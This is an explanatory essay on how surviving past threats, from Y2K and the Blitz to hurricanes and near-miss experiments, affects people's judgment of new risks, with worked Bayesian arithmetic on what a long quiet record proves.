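# How surviving past threats of catastrophe shapes judgment about new risks

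## What does it mean to survive a threat, and what should one conclude from it?

People judge a new danger partly by the dangers they have already survived. A town that a hurricane missed, an airline that has never had a fatal crash, and a country that prepared for a disaster that never came all draw on their record of survival when the next warning arrives. Psychologists study how such a record affects people's judgment, while statisticians and philosophers study how much it is worth as evidence. Both lines of research are now relevant to disputes about artificial intelligence, where some researchers warn of an unprecedented catastrophe and their critics answer that earlier predictions of disaster did not come true.

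### Four ways of coming through

Suppose engineers warn a town of a flood overnight, and the residents wake to dry streets. Perhaps the danger was never real, because a gauge upstream had failed and the river was not rising. Perhaps the flood came but crested a metre below the forecast. Perhaps it came at full height and the levee held back the water. Or perhaps the town was lucky, and the levee was about to give way when a bank collapsed upstream and the water ran into empty fields.

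These four cases call for different lessons, though a resident sees the same dry street in each. A faulty gauge is a reason to trust the next warning less, at least until someone repairs it. A low crest is a reason to revise the forecasting model and keep the levee. If the levee held, the warning was right, and cutting the maintenance budget because "the town never floods" would be a serious mistake. If a collapsed bank saved the town, the danger is as large as the engineers thought, and the levee offers less protection than anyone thought.

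The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, left people around the world in this position. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when 99 gave way to 00. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* reports estimates of about $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on preparation. On 1 January 2000, very little broke. David Eddy, a programmer who worked on the repairs, complains in Winter's *Separating Hype from Reality* that most people now think Y2K was a hoax, when nothing happened because of the repairs.

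Countries that seemed to have done less offer a test of Eddy's explanation. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", which on its face counts against Eddy. But the committee also admitted that it had been hard to learn how far other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared. Those countries may have faced less danger than feared because they relied on computers less than Washington supposed, or they may have prevented disruption by preparing better than it supposed. Deseret News, in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, reported that the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, thought more had gone wrong abroad than the press knew, because people were too embarrassed to talk about it. Nobody settled the matter, because the committee avoided any deep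 inquiry into whether the money was well spent, and Slate found that no other body had looked into it since.

Investigators who review near misses can establish why some of them, but not all, ended safely. US aviation officials classify pilots' reports of near midair collisions by the reason the aircraft did not hit each other. The federal table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* lists 180 reports for 2002. In 25 of them, only chance prevented a collision. In 81, a collision would probably have happened if neither pilot had acted, and in 39 the aircraft were never on course to collide. Officials could not classify or were still investigating the other 35, nearly a fifth of the total.

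Even these counts can leave out near misses. In *Understanding Accident Precursors*, Tamuz (2004) notes that a pilot who reports a near miss to this system can face enforcement action based on that report, which gives pilots a reason not to report. Tamuz also describes two aircraft that came dangerously close above New York's La Guardia Airport. The controllers filed no report because the incident fell outside the formal definition of an operational error. Organisations use such data despite these gaps because they have few accidents to study, a problem that March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) explored in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*.

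### Some terms

A *near miss* is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. For example, a driver looks down at a phone and drifts into the next lane, which happens to be empty. Dillon's examples in *Close encounters* are trees that stop a mudslide above a house and a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Dillon notes that people can take the same escape as proof that they are safe (a *resilient* near miss) or that they are exposed (a *vulnerable* one).

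A *false alarm* is a warning after which the event it warned of does not happen, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. The definition does not specify why the event did not happen, so it also includes sound warnings. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance: an owner was not wrong to insure a house just because it did not burn down. Mackie uses "near miss" only for events that came without a warning, and reports that the public often confuses the two terms.

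Probabilistic warnings are sound when they are *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If it rains on about three in ten of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. One dry day is almost no evidence either way, so checking calibration takes a long run of forecasts. Calibration is also not enough by itself, since a forecaster who announced 30% every day, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, would be calibrated but no help to anyone.

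*Survivorship bias* is the error of treating the cases that survived as typical of all cases. The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives a neat example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). David seeks out ten people aged a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet, and observes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned next to nothing about the diet, because he went looking for centenarians and would have found some even if the diet were bad for them. Had he picked the same ten at random when they were young, their all reaching a hundred would be good evidence for the diet. The error lies in how David chose the sample. (Whether humanity commits a similar error when it reads its own past, where it could never find a catastrophe that left no one to look, is the dispute over the "anthropic shadow".)

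A *novel risk* is a danger with no direct record of occurring, or one whose mechanism differs from those on record. A new medicine is an everyday example, since hardly anybody has taken it and nobody has had a bad reaction to it yet.

### How much a quiet record is worth

Survival is evidence about danger, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much it should change one's estimate. Someone using the rule considers how likely the evidence would be under each rival view of the danger. Then, as Thomas explains it, they shift their confidence towards the views that made the evidence likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. The result also depends on how plausible they found each view beforehand, which statisticians call the *prior*.

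Suppose a danger has existed for 80 years without causing a disaster, the risk is the same every year, and each year's outcome is independent of the others. If the yearly risk were 5%, the chance of getting through all 80 years would be 0.95^80, or 1.7%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 92%. Someone who began by thinking these two yearly risks equally likely should now think the lower one about 56 times as likely as the higher, so people who grow calmer after such a record are right to do so.

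| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of at least one disaster in the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

A long quiet record can rule out high risks, but it provides very little information about the small ones further down the table. Risks of 0.1% and 0.01% a year differ almost tenfold in the danger they pose over the coming century, yet 80 quiet years are nearly as likely under one as under the other. The record is also a weak test of calibration. A forecaster who had put the risk at 1% every year would have had a 45% chance of seeing no disaster, so the quiet years are only weak evidence against that forecast.

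Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, treat the general case, in which something could happen but has not yet happened in the data. The usual upper limit is the 95% bound, the risk at which a record with no events would occur only 5% of the time. For 80 years without an event, that bound is about 3.7% a year. A shortcut known as the rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials, here years, and gives 3.75%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they hear of an operation with no complications so far. After 100 operations without complications, a complication rate of 3% is still plausible.

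The ceiling is deliberately pessimistic, and using it as a best estimate can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling for the test's false-positive rate made the illness look less likely. Bayes' rule then gave a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate.

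A best estimate needs a prior. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, starts from a *uniform* prior, which treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* years without a disaster, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 80 years it is 1 in 82, or 1.2%. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts Laplace's own example, the sunrise. Believing the Earth to be 5,000 years old, he counted 1,826,213 past sunrises, which makes the chance of no sunrise tomorrow 1 in 1,826,215.

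If one accepts the uniform prior, eighty years without a disaster imply about a 45% chance of getting through the next hundred. This is the product of 81/82 for next year, 82/83 for the year after, and so on up to 180/181, in which everything cancels except 81/181. Fixing the risk at 1 in 82 throughout would give only 29%, because the estimate would not fall after each further quiet year.

There are good reasons not to use the uniform prior. It puts half its weight on risks above 50% a year, which hardly anyone would believe of a real danger. Winkler and colleagues also show that other priors commonly used as "noninformative" give very different answers when no events have been observed. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, has more weight near 0 and 100%. With it, the estimate for next year falls to 1 in 162 and the chance of another quiet century rises to about 67%.

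Allowing for the possibility that the disaster can never happen makes the biggest difference. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane did this, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) sets out the result. If we give "it can never happen" half the starting weight and spread the other half evenly over all possible yearly probabilities, as Laplace did, the chance of a disaster next year after *n* quiet years is 1/(*n* + 2)². After 80 quiet years, that is 1 in 6,724, and the chance of another quiet century is 99.3%.

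That jump, from 45% to 99%, comes entirely from allowing for the possibility that the danger was never real. Including that possibility is reasonable, since some dangers are not real. But how reassuring the result should be depends on the alternative being considered. The uniform prior puts most of its weight on high yearly risks, and 80 quiet years are strong evidence against those. If the plausible alternative is a risk of 0.1% a year, the same 80 years raise the probability that the danger was never real only from 50% to 52%.

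Winkler and colleagues prefer to build the prior from what people already know. In their worked example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent, a substance used in imaging, without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in about 15 patients in 10,000, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. The lower limit depends on the belief that the new agent resembles the old one.

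### When the record stops applying

All the arithmetic for the 80 years assumes that the danger ahead is of the same kind as the one on record and that its rate has not changed. Both assumptions can be wrong for a new risk.

Sandman (2014), who writes about risk communication, gives a hospital example in which the kind of danger changed. Every nurse has seen breaches of infection-control rules that made nobody ill, and many conclude that infection control is forgiving. They may be right about most germs. But experience with milder infections was a poor guide to Ebola, which two nurses in Dallas had caught from a patient just before Sandman wrote.

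A change in the rate weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose the danger took its present form only five years ago, because the technology behind it changed. Then only five of the 80 quiet years are evidence about the current danger, and the ceiling on the yearly risk rises from 3.7% to 45%.

When the record is too limited to estimate a risk, experts often calculate it from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any such figure is the chance of disaster provided that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a new machine will destroy the Earth, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw. The chance of a flaw then matters far more than the one-in-a-billion figure. The paper uses the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near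 Geneva, as its test case. A novel risk may therefore leave people with neither a usable record nor a reliable calculation, and a wide range of estimates is then reasonable.

Near misses add a further difficulty, because the same one can rightly alarm one person and reassure another, depending on what each knows. Sandman imagines a tank that has "almost exploded" many times. A safety engineer who knows that, say, one such incident in fifty ends in an explosion should find ten of them in a year alarming. A worker who doesn't know the ratio, but has seen hundreds of incidents and no explosion, has good evidence that they seldom end in one.

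Feeling calmer after an escape or a long quiet spell is therefore not in itself a bias. In an abstract that Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin write that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate" later danger. To show that an underestimate is illegitimate, a researcher has to work out what the experience warranted and then show that people's judgment departed from it. After 80 quiet years, lowering an estimate of the yearly risk from 5% to 1% may be good reasoning, but lowering it from 0.1% to zero is not.

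## Does a narrow escape make people bolder or more careful?

Before the Second World War, British planners expected bombing to make civilians panic. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence estimated that 60 days of raids would kill 600,000 people and wound twice as many. The government planned to send about 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables into London to keep order, as Jones recounts in *Air raids and the crowd* (2016). The bombers came in September 1940, but the expected mass flight from the capital did not happen. In *The Structure of Morale* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist J. T. MacCurdy offered an explanation that people still repeat.

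MacCurdy sorted people under the bombs into three groups. The first group died, and he set them aside because "corpses do not run about spreading panic" (quoted in MDedge's *The Blitz and COVID-19*). The second group had a "near miss". They felt the blast, saw the destruction, perhaps suffered wounds, and came out more afraid. The third group had a "remote miss". They heard the sirens and explosions but were unhurt, and they felt an excitement "with a flavour of invulnerability". On this account, a bombing campaign can leave most of a city braver than before, because far more people have a remote miss than a near miss.

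MacCurdy used "near miss" differently from researchers today. A Londoner in that group might have lost a leg or a brother, which people today would call a disaster. Many of his "remote misses" would now count as near misses, because the bomb could have hit the person's street but happened to hit another.

His evidence was thin. The bomb-disposal blog Standing Well Back summarises his near-miss group as people who are "horrified by the carnage" and deeply impressed by it. If horror is part of the definition, near misses increase fear by definition, and the scheme has no category for a man who walked calmly out of a wrecked house.

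Wartime information about morale was generally poor. Jones writes that the government relied at first on anecdotal reports from officials and on surveys by Mass-Observation, a social research organisation. The scientist Solly Zuckerman proposed a more rigorous survey in August 1941, complaining that existing studies of morale relied on "anecdotal information" and were "highly suspect and coloured", according to *War on fear*, a history of his work. Even the behaviour officials counted was ambiguous. They tracked how many people carried gas masks as a measure of readiness, but when few did in Liverpool in January 1941, intelligence officers took it as a sign of confidence. Historians still disagree about the basic facts. The official histories found no panic, while Angus Calder saw "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic" in the Britain of 1940.

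Irving Janis, an American psychologist, later reviewed the wartime evidence more systematically. His conclusions, as relayed by Vineberg (1965) in *Human Factors in Tactical Nuclear Combat*, a report for the US Army, partly support MacCurdy. A sizeable share of civilians who went through repeated raids gradually became less afraid, and in Britain this happened even as the raids grew heavier. But Janis expected this decline in fear to be widespread only where few people had close escapes. People who had narrowly escaped death, or had seen others die nearby, were likely to be more afraid in later raids. Vineberg thought this mattered for soldiers, who are bound to have some close escapes and who grow more tense the longer they are in combat.

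Some of the calm was also reasonable. Enemy action killed 60,595 British civilians during the whole war, about a tenth of what the committee had forecast for two months, and it killed 0.3% of London's population. A Londoner who had shared the planners' fears and then lived through a month of raids had good reason to be less afraid. To distinguish this from a feeling of invulnerability, researchers would need to know what people thought their chances were before and after a raid, and how they behaved as a result. Measuring fear alone would not be enough, because it does not reliably predict whether someone goes to a shelter.

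Writers have since applied MacCurdy's idea more widely than the evidence supports. MDedge applies it to Americans who came through the first wave of COVID-19 unharmed, using the example of a 92-year-old who kept going out because he did not like the apples at home. Standing Well Back suggests, from "instinct and a little experience", that bomb-disposal operators may start to feel invulnerable after mistakes that do not cause an explosion. Both suggestions are plausible, but the evidence offered for them is anecdotal.

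### Luck that looks like success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied this question experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They first asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the one who succeeded, and rated the one who failed quite differently. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, so working for NASA did not prevent the effect.

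These ratings are partly defensible, because in ordinary life a good result is some evidence of a good decision. The difference in ratings between the near miss and the failure is harder to defend if only luck separated them. But this study concerned blame, and people may forgive a lucky manager without misjudging the danger of the next mission.

In the second set of studies, which dealt with the danger itself, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. The screens that Dillon and Tinsley published show that everyone saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. In one exercise, students entered a vehicle's daily operations into a computer. They could consult estimates of wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on the results. People who had the near-miss information felt the risk was lower and chose the riskier course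 more often.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters, though the latter were not necessarily skilled at forecasting hazards. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Near-miss information strongly affected their decisions even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

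The results so far all pointed towards boldness, but Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, showed that an escape can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Their settings were a household in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who took a near miss as proof of safety (the resilient reading) made riskier choices afterwards. This effect weakened or reversed when people took the near miss as a warning (the vulnerable reading), and they were more willing to take precautions.

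Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, studied what leads people to see a narrow escape as reassurance or as a warning, and how that view affects their preparations. Dillon attributes the difference to what the escape brings to mind. If people think about the fact that no harm was done, the hazard can seem less threatening, but a reminder of the harm that nearly followed makes them feel vulnerable again.

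Near misses in terrorism, the subject of *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014), are especially easy to see as either reassuring or alarming. A bomb that fails to explode suggests that the attackers are incompetent, but it also means that they managed to plant it.

These experiments tested individuals, but airlines, space agencies and governments mostly decide in groups. Dillon notes that it is unclear which view would prevail in a meeting where half the people remember an escape as proof of safety and half remember it as a warning.

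### How an escape changes a choice

Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that people count a narrow escape as a success, as the NASA staff did with the lucky manager, because nothing broke and nobody died. That success makes the situation feel safer, even if their estimate of the odds stays the same. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk from calculated risk, and say that people base their next decision on felt risk.

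Suppose a driver knows that one car in ten stalls at a flooded crossing, and she got through last week. She still puts the odds at one in ten, but the risk now seems milder to her because she remembers reaching the far bank with dry feet, so she drives in. Someone who remembers water coming over the bonnet would give the same odds but might turn back.

Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people's feeling of risk and their estimate of its probability can differ after a narrow escape because the two come from different kinds of thinking. People work out a probability by following rules, but they form a feeling of risk by association, and a harmless outcome leaves harmless associations. In Dillon's later account, which divides risk into likelihood and consequences, an escape mainly changes people's sense of how dangerous the hazard is and leaves their judgment of its likelihood much as it was.

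The ratings of the manager directly support the first step. For the second, participants reported feeling less at risk, and the analysis suggested that they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. The third step is less secure because the experimenters controlled what people read but could not directly control how afraid they felt. The near-miss story may have changed both the feeling and the choice, without the feeling causing the choice.

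### Were they just learning from experience?

How much an escape should reassure people depends on how much evidence supported their original estimate. Suppose engineers put the chance of failure at 10% per mission, based on evidence equivalent to a record of 5 failures in 50 missions. Three more missions without a failure lower the estimate to 5 in 53, or 9.4%. If the 10% was a rough guess, equivalent to a record of only 1 failure in 10 missions, the same three missions lower it to 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

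That calculation treats the three missions as ordinary successes. If they were near misses, they should count as weaker evidence of safety, because each also showed a way the mission could fail. A near miss that reveals a previously unknown fault should raise the estimated risk of failure even though the mission survived, but people who count it only as a success ignore this information.

But even a small, justified change in the estimated risk can alter a decision. A homeowner who is barely willing to pay for flood insurance at a 10% risk may sensibly drop it at 9.4%. So a fall in insurance purchases after a narrow escape does not prove that people have made a mistake. To show a mistake, researchers need a design in which learning could not explain the difference, and some of their studies achieve this better than others.

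In their 2008 study, Dillon and Tinsley distinguished how risky a situation felt from how likely people thought failure was. If people had become bolder because they had learned that failure was less likely, their probability estimates should have fallen too. Dillon and Tinsley found that felt risk fell without people necessarily lowering those estimates. This is evidence against learning being the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

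Participants in the 2011 evacuation study instead receive the probability of damage. The design rules out learning only if they fully accept that figure and think it applies to them, since they then have no reason to adjust it for past luck. But they may doubt that it does apply. In real life, someone whose house stayed dry in the last storm may know that it stands on higher ground than the neighbours' houses, so a probability for the whole town would be too high for that house.

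The contrast between resilient and vulnerable near misses is weaker evidence of errors in judgment than it may seem. Telling people how nearly a tree hit the house draws their attention to harm, but it may also give them new information, in which case more caution is a correct response. The contrast does show that an escape has no fixed effect on how cautious people are, so anyone who describes a past escape to the public also influences what people do next.

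### A village where everyone knew the odds

A cleaner test would hold the danger constant, show people the odds throughout, and let them choose many times. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, used such data from seven earlier experiments with 841 undergraduates in Australia and Britain. Each student made 400 choices about where to live in a simulated landscape of three villages. They played for points and a bonus that averaged about $2.50.

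Houses in the safe village earned 10 points a round and never suffered a disaster. Houses in the other two villages earned about 15, but each house had a 0.9% chance per round of being hit by a disaster and losing hundreds of points. Disasters came in 1 round in 100 and struck 90% of the houses in one risky village, while in the other they came in 1 round in 10 and struck 9%. The computer displayed the frequency, scale and point losses of disasters throughout. During half the experiment, all three villages had nearly the same average return. In the other half, disasters caused larger losses, and the safe village was the best choice.

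In this world, a near miss meant that a student saw neighbouring houses blackened while their own was untouched. This gave students no reason to change their decisions, since the odds were shown on the screen before the disaster and stayed the same after it. Yet they became more likely to move, even though moving lost them points.

| What the student had just seen | Change in share moving, village with rare, large disasters | Change in share moving, village with frequent, small disasters |
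| --- | --- | --- |
| A disaster struck their own house | +53 percentage points | +45 percentage points |
| A disaster struck their neighbours only | +14 points | +8 points |
| A disaster struck another village | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The experiment that leaves the least room for learning found that near misses made people slightly more cautious, whereas Dillon and Tinsley had found that they made people bolder. But people's reactions still didn't match the risk. After their first direct hit, 474 of 681 students moved house, and 185 of those paid to move to another house in the same village, where the danger was exactly the same.

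The caution did not last either. Immediately after the first disaster, 70% of students moved, compared with 25% and 20% in the next two rounds. Almost a third of all participants suffered three or more disasters, so even those who had fled to the safe village must have gone back. Liang and colleagues suggest that the display may have contributed by reminding people how rare disasters were.

These students may have reacted differently from Dillon and Tinsley's participants because they could see the harm. A row of blackened houses next door is close to what Dillon calls a vulnerable near miss, while a resilient near miss involves no visible damage. Distance also seems to matter, since blackened houses in another village had no effect. Those distant disasters resemble MacCurdy's remote misses but produced no sign of the boldness he described, although the number of house moves is a crude measure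 of boldness.

Liang and colleagues compared the same people just before and just after an event, whereas Dillon and Tinsley compared people who knew about a near miss with others who did not. An escape could make someone jumpy for a minute and more relaxed over the following year, in which case both sets of results would be right. Neither experiment followed people long enough to test this.

### After the Loma Prieta earthquake

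On 17 October 1989 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area. Officials issued aftershock warnings for two months, so researchers could study how people who had just been through one disaster prepared for another. Dennis Mileti and Paul O'Brien studied residents of San Francisco and of Santa Cruz County, which was nearer the epicentre. They planned to send questionnaires to 800 households, according to the project's entry on Grantome, a database of research grants.

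Tierney (1994), in *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, reports that after the main earthquake, 66% of respondents in San Francisco and 75% in Santa Cruz believed that damaging aftershocks would come. Within two months, many had taken further precautions, such as securing household goods. The people most likely to heed the aftershock warnings and act on them were those who had suffered damage in the earthquake and then joined the emergency response, while people it had left unharmed tended to do less.

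Mileti and O'Brien suggested that people who come through the first impact with little or no loss may be prone to a "normalization bias". They assume that because the first shock did them no harm, later ones won't either. More generally, people with this bias infer that the next event will be as mild as the one they have already experienced.

Tierney calls this conclusion unwarranted, which is a little too strong. Aftershocks are usually weaker than the main earthquake, so a house that survived the main shock has already withstood stronger shaking than most aftershocks will cause. It is still a mistake to treat this as a guarantee, because the main shock may have weakened the house and an aftershock may be centred closer to it. Inspectors in San Francisco returned to most of the buildings they had marked as unsafe or restricted an average of four times in the first week, partly because aftershocks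 kept changing the buildings' condition.

The difference between the two groups also has other explanations. People with broken shelves and cracked chimneys had more to repair, and repairs are a natural time to secure things. Those who joined the emergency response saw injuries and wreckage firsthand and probably heard more about the risk. Mileti and O'Brien could not assign damage at random, so their survey cannot separate the effect of escaping harm from these differences.

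The survey also does not show that the earthquake made unharmed residents bolder. They did less than residents who suffered damage, but not necessarily less than they would have done without an earthquake. In the simulated villages, people reacted far less to a near miss than to a direct hit, but they were still more cautious than before it. Showing that the earthquake made unharmed residents bolder would require evidence of how they behaved beforehand, or how similar people behaved in a city that had felt no earthquake.

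The same gap weakens a well-known story from the Mississippi coast. Hurricane Camille struck there in 1969 with some of the strongest winds ever recorded in a storm reaching the United States. When Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005, some residents reportedly stayed because their houses had survived Camille, and some of them drowned. People on the coast later blamed confidence from surviving Camille for more deaths in 2005 than the storm itself had caused in 1969.

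That saying is only anecdotal evidence. A test of whether surviving Camille kept people at home would compare the share of all Camille survivors who left with the share among neighbours who had moved to the coast since. It would also have to account for age, because anyone who remembered 1969 was at least middle-aged by 2005, and older people may find it harder to leave for reasons unrelated to past storms.

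If the story is right, the people who stayed had an understandable reason to. Their houses had survived a storm with stronger winds than Katrina's, and the official hurricane categories measure wind speed. But Katrina was much larger and pushed a higher surge of water ashore, so a house that had stayed dry in 1969 could still flood in 2005.

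## Why does a long run without harm wear down caution?

People who stayed home for Katrina were judging by one unforgettable storm, but most experience of danger consists of years in which nothing happens. Those years can make people less careful in different ways. A worker at a chemical plant may go ten years without seeing a leak and conclude from this small sample that leaks hardly ever happen. A colleague may know exactly how often leaks happen but get so used to the alarm that they stop noticing it. The plant's managers may raise the pressure limit slightly each year because last year's pressure did no harm. A remedy for one of these problems might not help with the others.

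### Rare events and small samples

Suppose an activity ends badly 1 time in 100, and a large number of people each try it 50 times. About 60% of them will never see a bad outcome, because 0.99^50 is 0.605. Another 31% will see exactly one, which makes the danger look twice as large as it is, and the remaining 9% will see two or more. The average rate across the whole group matches the true risk, but if they vote on whether to take precautions, most voters will never have seen a bad outcome.

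If an activity has a 1% chance of causing harm each time, about 60% of people who do it 50 times will never be harmed. These people can become too relaxed without reasoning badly. By the rule of three, 50 trials without harm are consistent with a risk of up to about 6% per trial. A careful person would therefore not conclude that the activity is safe, but few people do this calculation.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed how much people's choices can depend on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. They gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options, for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making a choice that counted.

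In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Thirty-six percent of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled the buttons. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across all six problems. The *description-experience gap* is psychologists' term for this difference between choices people make from stated probabilities and choices they make from their own sample of outcomes.

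The students' samples explain much of this. They typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap may help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent who looked up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough would have read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one. Relying on experience leads people to worry too little about rare events, so the seizure feels less likely to the doctor than it is. The doctor may still give the better advice, because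 the vaccine is worth having despite that risk. Reading about a rare risk can cause too much concern, and a parent who dwells on the figure may refuse the vaccine.

Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled data from more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap nearly disappeared when both options were risky, but it was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one. In choices of the second kind, it also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Many decisions about precautions resemble these choices. Someone who buys insurance, for example, accepts a small certain loss to avoid a chance of a large one.

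Wulff and colleagues found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description, but not the only one. Fox and Hadar had suggested in 2006 that it might be the only cause, an objection described in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). In that case, people who miss the rare event would be responding sensibly to what they saw, and a larger sample would close the gap. Wulff and colleagues found that people stopped before seeing every possible outcome in 36% of trials. But when they looked only at trials in which a person's own sample came close to the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check. Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of the gap. Of the analyses that tried to measure how much weight people give to rare events they have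 experienced, 12 found too little and 14 found too much.

One possible reason is that people give extra weight to recent experience, which usually doesn't include a rare event. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Wulff and colleagues found the same pattern across studies where people chose when to stop sampling, but not where the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People who can choose when to stop may do so right after an outcome that settles their decision, which would make the last outcomes look more influential even if people weigh all outcomes equally.

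Flood insurance purchases show the effect of recent events outside the laboratory. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) compared records of large floods in the United States with the number of insurance policies in each community. The number rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. A model in which residents forget old floods, or never knew about them, fit the purchases better than one in which they use the whole history of the place. The share of residents who remember a flood can fall even if no individual forgets it, because some of the people who saw it move away.

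Gallagher also found that flood insurance purchases rose about a third as much in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, so people apparently respond to second-hand experience too. Federal policy may explain part of the rise in flooded communities, since households that accept disaster aid often have to buy flood insurance. Part of the later fall could come from those households letting their policies lapse.

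### Getting used to danger

People can also become less careful without changing their minds about the odds of harm. Someone who moves in beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains, though they know the trains still run. Psychologists call this weakening of a response *habituation*. In *risk habituation*, repeated exposure to a hazard that does no harm weakens a person's attention or caution.

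Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied how people respond less to computer and phone warnings they have seen before. They rely on a theory that the brain forms a model of something when it first appears, compares later appearances with that model, and responds less when they match. If that is right, the response should partly recover after a break and also return when the warning looks different. The decline can begin almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped steeply the second time people saw a warning.

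Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day, the participants saw the same 40 security warnings, four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed colour, gained a symbol, or moved as they appeared. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

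People might look at a warning less and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and reviewed phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and tested them on that list. At the start, students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

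Students in both groups saw nothing bad happen, but those who had installed a forbidden app became less careful than the others. A small sample of harmless experiences therefore cannot easily explain the fall to 55%, or the 21-point difference between the groups. The students also still cared about the risks. When the researchers asked afterwards how much the forbidden permissions worried them, the average answer was 6 out of 7. The main reservation is that the analysis leaves out 32 of the 134 students who signed up, who dropped out early.

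Physical danger is harder to study because researchers cannot repeatedly expose people to moving vehicles. Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021) used virtual reality in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*. Thirty-two students swept a virtual road with a real broom while a large sweeping machine repeatedly came up behind them, beeping, and turned back just before it reached them. This went on for up to 20 minutes. Over time, the students let the machine get closer before they looked round.

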